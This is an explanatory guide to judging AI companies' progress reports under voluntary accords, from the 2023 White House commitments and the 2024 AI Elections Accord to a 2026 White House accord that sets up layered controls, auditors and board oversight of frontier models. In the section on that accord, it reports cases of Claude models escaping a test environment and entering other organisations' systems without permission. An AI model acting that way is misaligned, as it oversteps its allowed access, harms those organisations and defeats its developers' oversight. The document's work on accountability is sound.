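# How to judge the progress reports AI companies publish after signing voluntary accords

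## What AI companies sign, and how they report back

A voluntary accord is a public set of promises that companies sign without being legally required to, and it sets no penalties for breaking them. Since 2023 the largest AI companies have signed several, some with governments and one mainly with each other. The promises range from testing models before release to labelling AI-made images of politicians. A company that signs is a signatory, and each separate promise is a commitment. Some months after signing, the company may issue a self-report, an account of what it has done to keep its commitments. The company decides what goes into it.

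Companies' progress reports freely mix claims about what the company did with claims about what resulted, and much of judging a report is telling the two apart. A company can show that it changed a written rule by publishing the rule. Showing that fewer voters heard a fake recording of a candidate requires measurement, preferably by someone outside the company.

### Why governments ask and companies agree

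Governments have often turned to accords when they had no law to apply. In its September 2023 fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the promises "an important bridge to government action" and said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. Five months later Congress had still passed no law on AI in politics, as O'Brien and Swenson (2024) noted in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*. President Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, he told reporters that the 2026 accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The Biden administration presented its accord as a stopgap, whereas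 Trump seems closer to treating self-policing as the aim, though the 2026 text leaves room for later laws.

The companies' motives are harder to establish, because what executives say on signing day is partly publicity. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that no single company, government or civil society organisation could deal alone with election deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices). Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told them that companies have a vested interest in keeping their tools out of election interference. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote of building "trust with customers and the public" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

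Signing also required little of the companies. O'Brien and Swenson judged that vague commitments and the lack of binding requirements probably helped win over such a mixed group of companies in 2024. Several of the big platforms had helped broker that agreement, so they helped shape the promises they would later have to account for.

### Four accords

The first accord came from the White House in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) groups them under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks. They promised to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to help outsiders find and report flaws.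 They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and to publish their systems' capabilities and limits. Finally, they promised to prioritise research on risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. The White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had also signed, bringing the total to 16 companies.

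The AI Elections Accord is narrower. Technology companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, a year when more than 40 countries were to vote. Twenty companies signed at first, and the conference, which coordinates the signatories, now lists 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The full text, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), contains eight commitments that run "through 2024". They cover realistic AI-made audio, video and images that fake a candidate or election official, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. They don't cover written text of the kind a chatbot produces, or models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The companies promised, among other things, to seek to detect deepfakes, to address them "appropriately"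 and to tell the public how they were doing so, but they did not promise to ban or remove them.

Three months later the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced 16 signatories, including companies from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to explain their approach to safety in public and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations were added in February 2025.

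The newest voluntary accord is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to four layers of internal and outside control over their most advanced models. The White House has since listed xAI, Elon Musk's company, as SpaceX. Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time. The September text gave no dates. The companies agreed on the first ones with the White House in December, and the earliest is 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

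### The forms a report takes

None of this specifies what a progress report should look like. The companies that signed the Elections Accord promised transparency but didn't agree on a format, length or date, and what they published took several forms.

- A page on the accord's own site. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* gathers company statements about the months from February to September 2024. Google grouped its work under headings for commitments 1 to 7. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent a single paragraph about one change to its rules. LG AI Research described an AI assistant for the LG Group's own employees, although the accord does not cover products of that business kind.
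- A company blog post. Nota's *Update on the AI Elections Accord* is one, and in it Nota describes other signatories' work too, including GitHub's rule change.
- A reply to a legislator or a researcher. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories in May 2024 to ask what they had done. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to all 27 that December.
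- A standard questionnaire, with the same questions in the same order for every signatory, so that a reader can lay the answers side by side. The Elections Accord came without one. The Brennan Center's letter is the nearest equivalent: it asked each company for a written statement of specific actions, with links to public evidence, but left the company to arrange its answer as it liked.
- Nothing. In its scoring sheets (2025), the Brennan Center entered "No submission" where a company had sent no report through a given channel.

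When a researcher finds no report from a company, that is weak evidence that the company did nothing, because it may have done the work without writing it up. It is stronger evidence that the company didn't keep its promise of transparency, though a company that ignored the researcher's letter may still have published something elsewhere.

### One promise, five terms

Suppose a firm called Tern Audio sells a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Tern signs an accord and promises to stop customers from using the tool to fake the voices of election candidates. As part of that promise, it will put a free detector online by 1 June so that anyone can check whether a clip came from Tern's tool.

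In March, Tern adds a sentence to its terms of use that forbids customers from copying a candidate's voice without consent. This is a policy update, meaning a change to a written rule such as a usage policy or a safety framework. Anyone with an old copy of the page can confirm the change, but the rule alone does not prevent customers from copying voices.

The detector is a deliverable, meaning a promised thing whose existence, date and content an outsider can check. If it goes live on 9 June and works only for English, an outsider can find out in an afternoon that Tern kept this part of its promise eight days late and that the detector is no use to a voter in Mexico.

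In November Tern announces that it has closed 412 accounts for faking candidates. That figure is an output, a count of what the company did. On its own, it doesn't show how much abuse Tern stopped. Tern may have caught nearly everyone or hardly anyone, and the people behind the 412 accounts may have opened new ones. If the figure doubles the following year, Tern may be policing its tool better, or more people may be abusing it.

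An outcome is a change in the harm or behaviour that the commitment was meant to affect. For Tern, it would be fewer fake recordings of candidates, made with its tool, reaching voters. Tern would struggle to count these even if it tried, because customers download the recordings and post them elsewhere.

Independent verification means that someone the company does not control checks a claim using evidence beyond the company's word. It can apply to any of Tern's claims. A researcher can look up archived copies of the terms of use or run test clips through the detector without asking anyone. To check the 412 closures, the researcher would need access to Tern's account records, which only Tern can grant. Suppose a university team opens ordinary accounts, tries to copy the voices of 50 candidates and succeeds with 31. That result would be important evidence about Tern's safeguards, but it would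 not measure the outcome, which is how many fakes voters heard.

Real statements fall into roughly the same categories, though less neatly. The AI Elections Accord site lists GitHub's April 2024 change to its acceptable use rules, which is a policy update. McAfee's Deepfake Detector, launched that August, resembles a deliverable, except that the accord never named it or set a date for it. Adobe wrote that it had helped a coalition on content labelling grow to more than 3,300 members, which is an output, though partly the work of others. Even critics tend to ask for outputs. When the accord was new, the Brennan Center wanted monthly reports on, among other things, how much AI-generated content companies had removed, how often they had blocked users and how many moderators they employed. Those figures would have been much more useful than what most readers got, but they would not have measured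 the effect on voters.

### The case for accords, and the case against

The simplest argument for voluntary accords is that they are fast. The White House met with four chief executives in May 2023 and had commitments from seven companies by 21 July. Legislation takes far longer, and AI products change in the meantime.

Voluntary accords are also flexible. The signatories of the Elections Accord include a chip designer (Arm), a voice-cloning company (ElevenLabs) and social networks, and a single detailed rule would suit few of them. Clegg said nobody was trying "to impose a straitjacket on everybody". Accords can also cross borders where a national law cannot. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had signed in Seoul, given how differently the two countries regulate technology.

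An accord can also serve as a trial run for law. Companies try out a practice, officials see what works, and legislators then use that experience to write the rule. This has happened at least in part, since the White House described President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as building on that summer's commitments. The 2026 signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into laws or regulations.

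The main objection is that companies get credit for signing, before they have done anything. Free Press, a campaign group, responded on the day of the Munich announcement with *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), which had "More Empty Promises" in its headline. The Brennan Center was more measured. It had praised the companies for signing and said they could make a real difference if they followed through. After collecting their reports for a year, it concluded in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that many of them had enjoyed public goodwill without accounting for what they did next, because reporting was not compulsory. It also found that outsiders often could not verify the progress that companies did report.

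Some complaints that AI companies broke their promises go further than the evidence supports. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeats an April 2024 Politico report about an earlier summit at Bletchley, England. Four developers had agreed there to let testers examine models before release, and three had reportedly not yet done so. This evidence is second-hand, and it shows a delay of some months rather than a refusal.

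A company can also promise what it already does. The Brennan Center pointed out that many of the Munich pledges closely resembled ones that half of the companies had made to the White House the summer before. Deutscher noted that the six companies in the 2026 accord had already put several of its practices in place. Such a promise may still be worth having, because it makes a practice harder to drop quietly. But a reader who does not know what a company was doing before it signed will credit the accord with work that predates it.

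Commitments can also expire, and the Munich ones covered only 2024. In June 2026, ahead of the American midterm elections, 24 civil society groups asked technology companies to commit or re-commit to them and to publish figures on enforcement. In their letter, *A Call to Tech Companies* (Verified Voting, 2026), the groups wrote that "policies are not enough" and that several platforms had rolled back their election programmes over the previous year and a half.

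Poor reporting weakens the case for voluntary accords most where they are meant to serve as a rehearsal for law. Governments can still gather signatures quickly, and companies can still adapt a promise to their own products, even if nobody reports on the results. But legislators learn little from a trial whose participants describe different things in different terms, or say nothing. The Elections Accord had no agreed measures of progress, and the Brennan Center found that what companies told the public varied widely as a result. The 2026 accord improves on this by setting dates. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that on the day it was signed the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, even spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. Yet the pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan reported on 6 December, the companies have a deadline for hiring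 outside auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

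## Turning an accord into a checklist

Before opening a company's progress report, an assessor should write down what the company promised and what would show that it had kept those promises. A reader who opens the report first tends to judge whatever the company chose to include. For example, LG AI Research reported a staff assistant under the AI Elections Accord. An assessor with a list of the promised actions would have seen immediately that the assistant fit none of them.

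Making the list takes five steps.

1. Copy the promise word for word and split it into single actions. A new verb usually means a new action.
2. Mark each action as required or merely suggested.
3. Decide which signatories it can apply to.
4. Give it a date, or write "no date" if the companies set none.
5. Write down what evidence would count as done, partly done and not done.

### Splitting one sentence

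Suppose the accord Tern Audio signed contains another promise: "Companies will help the public to recognise cloned voices by sharing sample recordings with researchers before each national election. This might include training for election officials."

This commitment contains two actions, sharing recordings and training officials. An assessor who lists them as a single item won't know how to mark it if Tern does only one. Helping the public is the purpose of these actions, so Tern doesn't have to prove that anyone got better at recognising voices.

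The word "by" makes sharing the recordings a requirement, because it ties the promise to that particular act. Tern can't keep the promise by running a poster campaign. "Might include" makes the training optional, so Tern breaks no promise if it trains nobody. If it trains a thousand officials well but shares no recordings, it has still broken its promise.

The deadline for sharing the recordings is the day of each national election. The assessor can then specify what evidence each rating requires. The commitment is "done" if researchers outside the company confirm that they received the recordings before polling day. It is "partly done" if the recordings arrived late, or arrived before one election but not the next. It is "not done" if Tern admits that it sent nothing, or if the researchers it names say they received nothing. If the assessor finds no evidence either way, the entry should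 read "no evidence found" rather than "not done".

Real accords often use softer words than these. In the Munich Security Conference's short list of the eight commitments in the AI Elections Accord, one commitment is "seeking to detect" deceptive content on companies' platforms. This is only a promise to try, so a platform that missed a fake has still kept it if it ran a detection system. The same list includes open-source tools "where appropriate", but each company decides what is appropriate, so the tools are optional. Companies also promised to keep "continuing to engage" with civil society groups and academics. A company that already held four such meetings a year can keep that promise by continuing at the same rate, so the assessor needs to know how many it held before signing.

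The assessor also has to decide which companies each promise applies to. The promises to detect and address fakes concern content on the companies' own platforms. Arm designs chips and runs no social network, so it should be marked "not applicable". Marking it "not done" would make Arm look negligent, while "done" would give it credit for nothing. The assessor should make these decisions based on what each company sells, before any company can argue that an inconvenient promise doesn't apply to it.

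### The text of the 2026 accord

The White House accord of September 2026, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures, so an assessor can work through all of it. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models need robust processes for resolving problems promptly, and they set out four layers of controls and audits.

- Internal controls. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, both during training and once they are in use. (Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the wording in full, and it covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls are also meant to keep models from hacking, or getting into technical systems in ways that nobody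 intended.
- An internal checking team. Each company is to "empower" a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor. Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. The auditor assesses whether those same controls work as intended.
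- A board committee. Each company is to designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee oversees the work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These four layers break down into eleven actions. Three are internal controls: monitoring in training, monitoring in use, and preventing unintended access. Three more involve the checking team, which the company has to empower and which then has to check the controls and get problems fixed. The auditor layer has two actions, engaging an auditor and getting its assessment, which are counted separately because they may happen a year apart. The last three are at the board level, where the company designates a committee, the committee oversees the work and reads the reports, and it makes sure problems are fixed.

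News reports differ on whether companies "must" or "should" put the layers in place. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries a story from the Indian news agency ANI, uses "must", while Mascellino's account uses "should". An assessor can check the signed pages, which Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network. The verb matters less than usual here because the signatories closed by writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which makes the layers a requirement for all six companies in either case.

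The word "like" in "areas like cybersecurity" is harder. Read strictly, it makes the three areas only examples, so a company could monitor for hacking and chemical weapons, ignore biology, and say it had kept its promise. I would be surprised if any of the six tried this, but an assessor should mark the monitoring as required and note that the companies named the areas only as examples.

A small copying error can reverse the meaning of a promise. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes the companies as pledging that models will not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways". The other outlets have "unintended ways", which is plainly what the signatories meant. An assessor who built a checklist from Duball's version would be asking companies to stop their models from working as intended.

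The companies included that clause because some of them had already had incidents during testing. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models left a test environment, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. Another such incident in 2027 would show that a company's controls failed on that occasion, not that it had none, so the assessor should record the incident without automatically changing the entry to "not done".

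The auditor's job under the accord is to assess whether the controls work "as intended" by the company. The companies did not promise to have an auditor assess whether those controls are enough, so a company with one weak control that works perfectly could get a clean assessment.

Deciding who the accord applies to takes some care, even with only six signatories. The White House now lists xAI as SpaceX, so the assessor has to say which company's board is supposed to form the committee. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also trains its own models. None of the wording these outlets quote defines a frontier model, so the assessor should list the models that count for each company and explain why.

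The four layers also don't commit the signatories to publishing anything. The signatories wrote that the layers would give the public confidence, but the reports described in the layers go to a board committee.

### Five items with dates

The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report of deadlines for "four central goals". Stan lists five items from the statement the White House posted on X that evening. The two counts are consistent because the internal controls have two deadlines (one for a roadmap and one for minimum standards) and the other three layers have one each.

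For each item, the assessor should write down the weakest act that would satisfy the wording, and count the item as "done" if the company did at least that. Evidence of how much the company did should go in a separate column, so that the checklist distinguishes a company that did the minimum from one that did a great deal.

| Due | Item | Weakest act that satisfies the wording | Evidence of substance |
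|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give a few existing employees a team name, with no new time or powers | The team's head, size and starting date; whom it reports to; a written power to delay a release or order a repair |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a small piece of work that starts later | The auditor's name; the models and controls it will examine; its access to staff and records; its other business with the company; a finishing date |
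| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Post a page of controls the company already has, with "2027" as the timeline | Named controls, some of them new; a date for each; the models they cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Approve a document that describes current practice and call it the minimum | The text, or an outsider's confirmation of it; a standard that a model could fail; what the company does when one fails |
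| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Plan a meeting, then postpone it | The date of the meeting; the members and their ties to the company; the papers they read; what they decided |

The items in the table follow Stan's summary. An assessor who plans to publish a verdict should copy the exact wording from the White House statement and look for each company's own version, since a company may word its promise differently.

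The December items are narrower than the September text. In September the companies promised to "empower" a checking team, but by 31 December they only have to form one. The difference can be serious. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over that hack. On this account, people inside the company had noticed a problem but lacked the power to get it dealt with. So the checklist needs one line for forming the team, with a date, and another for empowering it, marked "no date".

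Of the five items, only the roadmap has to be public. A company could keep the other four promises by forming its team, hiring its auditor, writing its standards and holding its board meeting, all without telling anyone outside. An assessor would have no way of knowing, so "No evidence found" may be a common entry in January.

### The auditor and the board meeting

The commitment to hire an auditor shows how the grades work. It is done if the company and the auditor both confirm that they signed a contract by 31 December. It is partly done if the company has chosen an auditor but is still negotiating, or if they signed in January. It is not done if the company says it has hired nobody. A contract signed in October counts as done, because 31 December is only the deadline. A later comparison with what the company was doing before it signed the accord will address whether the accord had anything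 to do with an October contract.

Even the best grade here is only weak evidence of safety, because the companies have set no date for the auditor to finish a first assessment. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive the assessment in 2028 and still meet every published deadline. The checklist should include a separate line, "auditor completes a first assessment: promised, no date". If a company or its auditor later gives a finishing date, the assessor can add it and judge them against it.

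The accord also named no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the day after the signing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. A contract with an unknown firm that has never examined an AI model would still satisfy the word "hire".

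The missing date also makes the board meeting less useful. The committee is supposed to review compliance by the end of January, only a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so some auditors will hardly have started. Unless the auditor began work well before the deadline, the directors will probably have to rely on what the company's own staff tell them. An assessor who learns that the meeting took place should ask whether the directors had received anything from the auditor.

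If the promise is only to "aim" to hold a meeting, a company that planned one for 28 January and moved it to March has kept the promise as worded. The fairest entry is "done" for the wording, with "no meeting held" in the column for substance. A company that never scheduled a meeting did not aim to hold one, so its entry should be "not done".

### Keeping the list up to date

A checklist based on the 3 December statement can go out of date within days, since any of the six companies may name its auditor or publish its roadmap before the deadline. The assessor should therefore search again just before using it, checking each company's news and safety pages, the auditors' sites and the White House account that carried the statement. Filings with financial regulators are also worth checking, because a company has strong reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. Duball notes, for example,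 that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale discusses the legal risks of its products.

The assessor should record the date of every announcement, save a copy and match it to a line on the checklist. For example, "We are in talks with several leading auditors" belongs on the auditor line and counts as partly done at most. If a search finds nothing, the assessor should also record when and where they looked.

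The promises may also change. The companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters after the signing that "this is a start", as Duball reports. If the companies move a deadline, the assessor should keep the old date on the list beside the new one. Otherwise a company that missed a January deadline and then agreed to an April one will appear to have been on time.

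### Promises too vague to check

Some promises are too vague to split into checklist items. In their 2023 commitments to the White House, companies committed "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. It is hard to say what act would fulfil this promise. A bigger budget might count, or a direct line to the chief executive, or new software. A company could dismiss half the team, give the remaining staff better tools and say in good faith that it had empowered them. The companies also set no deadline and no baseline for measuring change.

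The 2026 accord uses the same verb but specifies the team's job, which is to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An assessor can ask for an example of a problem the team found and the date the company fixed it. The assessor can also check whether the company formed the team by the December deadline.

It is best to copy a promise like the one from 2023 onto the list, mark it "too vague to check" and leave it out of any score. The number of trust and safety staff may be worth collecting, but it shouldn't stand in for the promise. The companies never promised to raise that number, and a company whose headcount fell has not necessarily broken its word. It is also useful to count the vague promises, because the count helps in judging the accord itself. If a third of an accord is too vague to check, the people negotiating the next one should know.

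### Asking for no more than the company promised

An assessor who knows a lot about AI safety will have opinions about what companies ought to do, and those opinions easily get into the checklist. The promise to hire an external auditor might become the question "Has an accredited auditor examined all of the company's models and published its findings?" This question adds four demands to the promise: accreditation, coverage of every model, a completed examination and publication. All six companies could fail it on 1 January without having broken a single commitment. They would be right to complain, and readers might then distrust the assessor's sound findings too.

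The remedy is to write verbatim indicators. An indicator is a yes-or-no question that is drawn from a commitment and can be answered with evidence. A verbatim indicator keeps the commitment's words and changes only the grammar, as in "Did the company hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026?" Anyone can check it by comparing the question with the commitment and looking for added words. These are usually adjectives, especially "public", "adequate" and "regular". A question about the auditor can include "independent" because the companies used that word in September, but the assessor should cite the September text.

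A checklist that copies the accord's words still requires some judgement. One assessor may accept two people as a team, while another may want ten. A director who owns shares in the company may or may not be "independent". The assessor has to choose a reading, and should write it down before the reports arrive and apply it to all six companies. When two readings are equally natural, the more lenient one is safer, because a verdict of "not done" will then hold even if the company disputes it.

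This approach favors companies that word their promises loosely. A company that promised only to "seek" something will nearly always pass, so a table of passes and failures could make it look more reliable than a more ambitious company that named a date and missed it by a week. The column for substance helps correct this, as does printing the exact promise next to each result, which lets readers see how little a company had to do to pass.

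The assessor can put further questions on a second, unscored list. These include whether a company publishes its auditor's findings, whether its minimum standards are strict enough, and how it responded to demands the government made after the signing. For example, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents. Readers will want to know how each company responded to this serious request, but it belongs on the second list because the four layers the companies signed in September contain no promise to report incidents to the government.

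## Collecting the reports and rating what they say

Once the checklist is ready, the assessor collects every report the signatories have made and notes where there isn't one. It is best to start from the list of signatories. For the Elections Accord, this is the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, which has 27 names. Each name gets a row in a table, and each place where a company might have reported gets a column. NetApp, a data storage company, signed the accord but filed nothing in any of the places where the Brennan Center looked, so a researcher who started from the reports would have missed it.

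The Center built a grid like this for its February 2025 assessment of the accord. It also published its scoring sheets, so anyone can add up the ratings and check its percentages.

### Three chances to report

Senator Mark Warner gave the companies their first chance to report on 14 May 2024, when he wrote to the 26 that had signed by then and asked them to answer nine questions within ten days. He had just told reporters that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). The topics of his questions, published in his office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), included labels for AI-made media, voter education, detection tools and ways for victims of impersonation to complain. He did not ask directly how companies had assessed their models for election risks,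 although that is the accord's second commitment.

The companies' second chance to report was the progress page on the accord's website, which covered work up to September 2024. The Center could not find out when the companies were invited to contribute, so it is unclear how long they had.

The Center itself provided the third chance. On 18 December 2024 it began writing to all 27 signatories, asking them to go through the accord's numbered commitments one by one. Twelve replied. The Center had set the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but the 16th was a Thursday, and Arm and Microsoft both wrote back to ask which day it meant. Amazon (2025) replied on 28 January, blaming staff absences for the delay, and the Center still counted its answer. Several requests went to general press addresses just before Christmas, so some of the companies that never replied may have missed the email.

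An assessor who writes to the six signatories of the 2026 accord can avoid most of this trouble. The request should go to a named person, carry the correct date, and ask them to confirm receipt. It should also list every item on the checklist, so that a company can't avoid a question without visibly skipping it. Follow-up requests are also worth sending. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a letter to technology companies that March, before the midterm elections, which Warner presented as a follow-up to his 2024 requests.

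### How many companies replied

The Brennan Center found that 85 percent of companies gave Senator Warner some information, and that fewer than half used each of the other two channels. These figures depend on how the assessor counts. For instance, an assessor could get four different percentages from the replies to Warner.

| Replies | Companies | Share | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
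| 19 | 24 | 79% | The letters that were public on 7 August 2024 |
| 20 | 24 | 83% | The same letters plus one from ElevenLabs |
| 22 | 26 | 85% | LinkedIn and GitHub as well, because Microsoft, which owns them, mentioned them in its letter |
| 22 | 27 | 81% | Zefr as well, which Warner never contacted |

Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) gives the first of these counts, and MeriTalk (2024) names the same 19 companies. The file name of ElevenLabs's letter dates it 8 August, eleven weeks after the deadline. Senator Mark Warner's office evidently added the letter afterwards, since its *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) now lists 20 replies. The same page names the four companies that sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. The Center's 85 percent matches the third row of the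 table.

The "less than half" figure for the progress page is harder to reproduce. The AI Elections Accord page has entries from 14 companies, which is 52 percent of 27, and the Center's sheets contain ratings for the same 14. But another copy of the page, the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, has only 13 entries, or 48 percent, because ElevenLabs is missing. The Center may have used that version. It may also have counted Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub as one company, which would leave 12 entries. About half of the signatories reported on the page by any of these counts, so the finding still holds. An assessor should print the number of companies next to the percentage and say which copy of the page it came from, so that readers don't have to guess.

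Counting twelve replies to the Center's own request involves a similar choice. Eleven companies answered for themselves in the sheets, and the twelfth is LinkedIn, which Microsoft mentioned in its email.

### How the ratings work

The Brennan Center compared each report with each of the accord's eight commitments and chose one of three ratings, which its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains.

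- "Commitment met per self-report": the company described specific actions that covered the whole commitment. In practice this meant most of the examples the accord gives.
- "Demonstrated partial satisfaction of commitment per self-report": the company covered only part of the commitment, or mentioned a broad initiative without saying what it had done.
- "Commitment not met or no information provided": the company filed no report, or filed one that left this commitment out.

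The raters were stricter where the accord uses binding words, such as "by sharing best practices", and more lenient where it says "this might include". That distinction is right, but they still used the accord's examples as the standard for "met", which turned some optional actions into requirements. ElevenLabs, for example, got "partial" on transparency in all three channels, partly because it did not discuss publishing figures on the content it had removed. The accord says only that transparency "may include" such figures.

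The Center also rated a commitment "not applicable" if the company said it didn't apply, or if the company's products gave it no reasonable way to keep the commitment, as with Arm.

An assessor needs some rule for exemptions, but this one produced uneven results. Gen and McAfee both sell security software to consumers, yet the Center excused Gen from detecting fakes but not from addressing them, and did the reverse for McAfee. It didn't explain the difference in the sheets. NetApp runs no social network either, but it got no exemptions and so received "not met" on all eight commitments. Settling exemptions at the checklist stage makes it easier to treat similar companies alike.

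On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments across the three channels, and 75 percent in their replies to Warner. These averages seem to leave out companies that filed nothing. When the sheets for the Warner letters are added up, companies that replied got at least a "partial" on 121 of 160 applicable ratings, or 76 percent, which is very close to the Center's 75 percent. If missing reports are counted, the share across all three channels is 238 of 574, or 41 percent. An assessor should give both figures, because the higher one shows how thorough the reports were and the lower one shows how much companies told the public across all the opportunities to report.

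### Google's changing rating

Google reported three times on its promise to educate the public, and its rating went from "met" to "partial" and back to "met". The Center rated the promise "met" after Google's reply to Senator Warner, which described election information panels on several services, €25 million for media literacy programmes and support for the Global Fact Check Fund. A few months later, Google's progress page covered the subject in part of one sentence, and the Center rated it "partial". There is no sign that Google had closed any of these programmes in between; the progress page just gave less detail than the reply to Warner.

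The two reports do differ, but slightly less than the Brennan Center suggests. To show how vague the progress page was, the Center quotes Google's sentence about supporting media literacy, but omits words including the name of the Global Fact Check Fund, a fund that helped earn Google a "met" for its letter. (The raters had counted the fund under a different commitment, on working with civil society.) The Center's main article also describes the €25 million as a contribution to the fund, while its appendix says the money went to media literacy programmes and lists the fund separately. An assessor should copy the company's full sentence into the grid and rate that, because a summary can change the meaning.

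OpenAI's ratings show the same problem with a different commitment. The Center rated OpenAI's letter to Warner "not met" on assessing models, because it didn't mention any risk assessments or red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). But in the same week that Warner sent his questions, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI already had a network of outside red-teamers. OpenAI described this work when the Center wrote to it that winter, and its rating rose to "met". Warner hadn't asked about this work, which probably explains much of the original gap. Of the 17 signatories the Center rated on this commitment using the Warner letters, ten got "not met".

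These ratings therefore measure what a company wrote, and only indirectly what it did. A company with a good programme can score badly if it reports its work carelessly. Companies can also score well for doing very little. For example, Inflection told the Center that it had no formal watermarking system yet and was researching the options, and it received a "partial" rating on developing technology to mitigate the risk.

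### What to write when a company is silent

Across the sheets, the Center gave 336 "not met" ratings. It gave 220 of them (65.5 percent) because a company passed up a chance to report, and the other 116 (34.5 percent) because of gaps in reports that companies did file.

A company that didn't report through one channel had often reported through another. Meta didn't answer the Center's email, so it received eight "not met" ratings for that channel, even though it had written to Warner at length and contributed to the progress page. Only NetApp and Zefr reported through none of the three channels.

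A company's silence is mainly evidence that it has not met the accord's sixth commitment, transparency to the public. If the Center had counted missing reports only against that commitment, 25 of those 220 ratings would have stayed "not met" and the other 195 would have become "unknown". Even 25 may be too many, because the companies had not promised to answer emails from a think tank.

A single "not met" label also hides several very different situations. An assessor should use a separate entry for each.

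- **No report.** The company received a request and sent nothing, as NetApp did.
- **Not addressed.** The company reported but skipped this promise. Anthropic told Warner about seven of the eight commitments and left out public education.
- **Company says no.** Trend Micro, a security company, told Warner that it had not created resources specifically for independent media and civil society groups. This is much stronger evidence than silence, and it deserves some credit for candour.
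- **Not asked.** Warner's office never contacted Zefr, so the Center marked it "not applicable" for his letter. But it gave Zefr eight "not met" ratings for the September progress page. Zefr reposted the Munich Security Conference text of the accord under a heading dated October 2024. If it signed that month, the Center marked it down for missing a page that was finished before it joined.
- **Closed.** TrueMedia, a non-profit that made a deepfake detector, ceased operations on 14 January 2025, two days before the Center's deadline. The Center sensibly marked it "not applicable" for that request and kept the ratings for its earlier letter to Warner.
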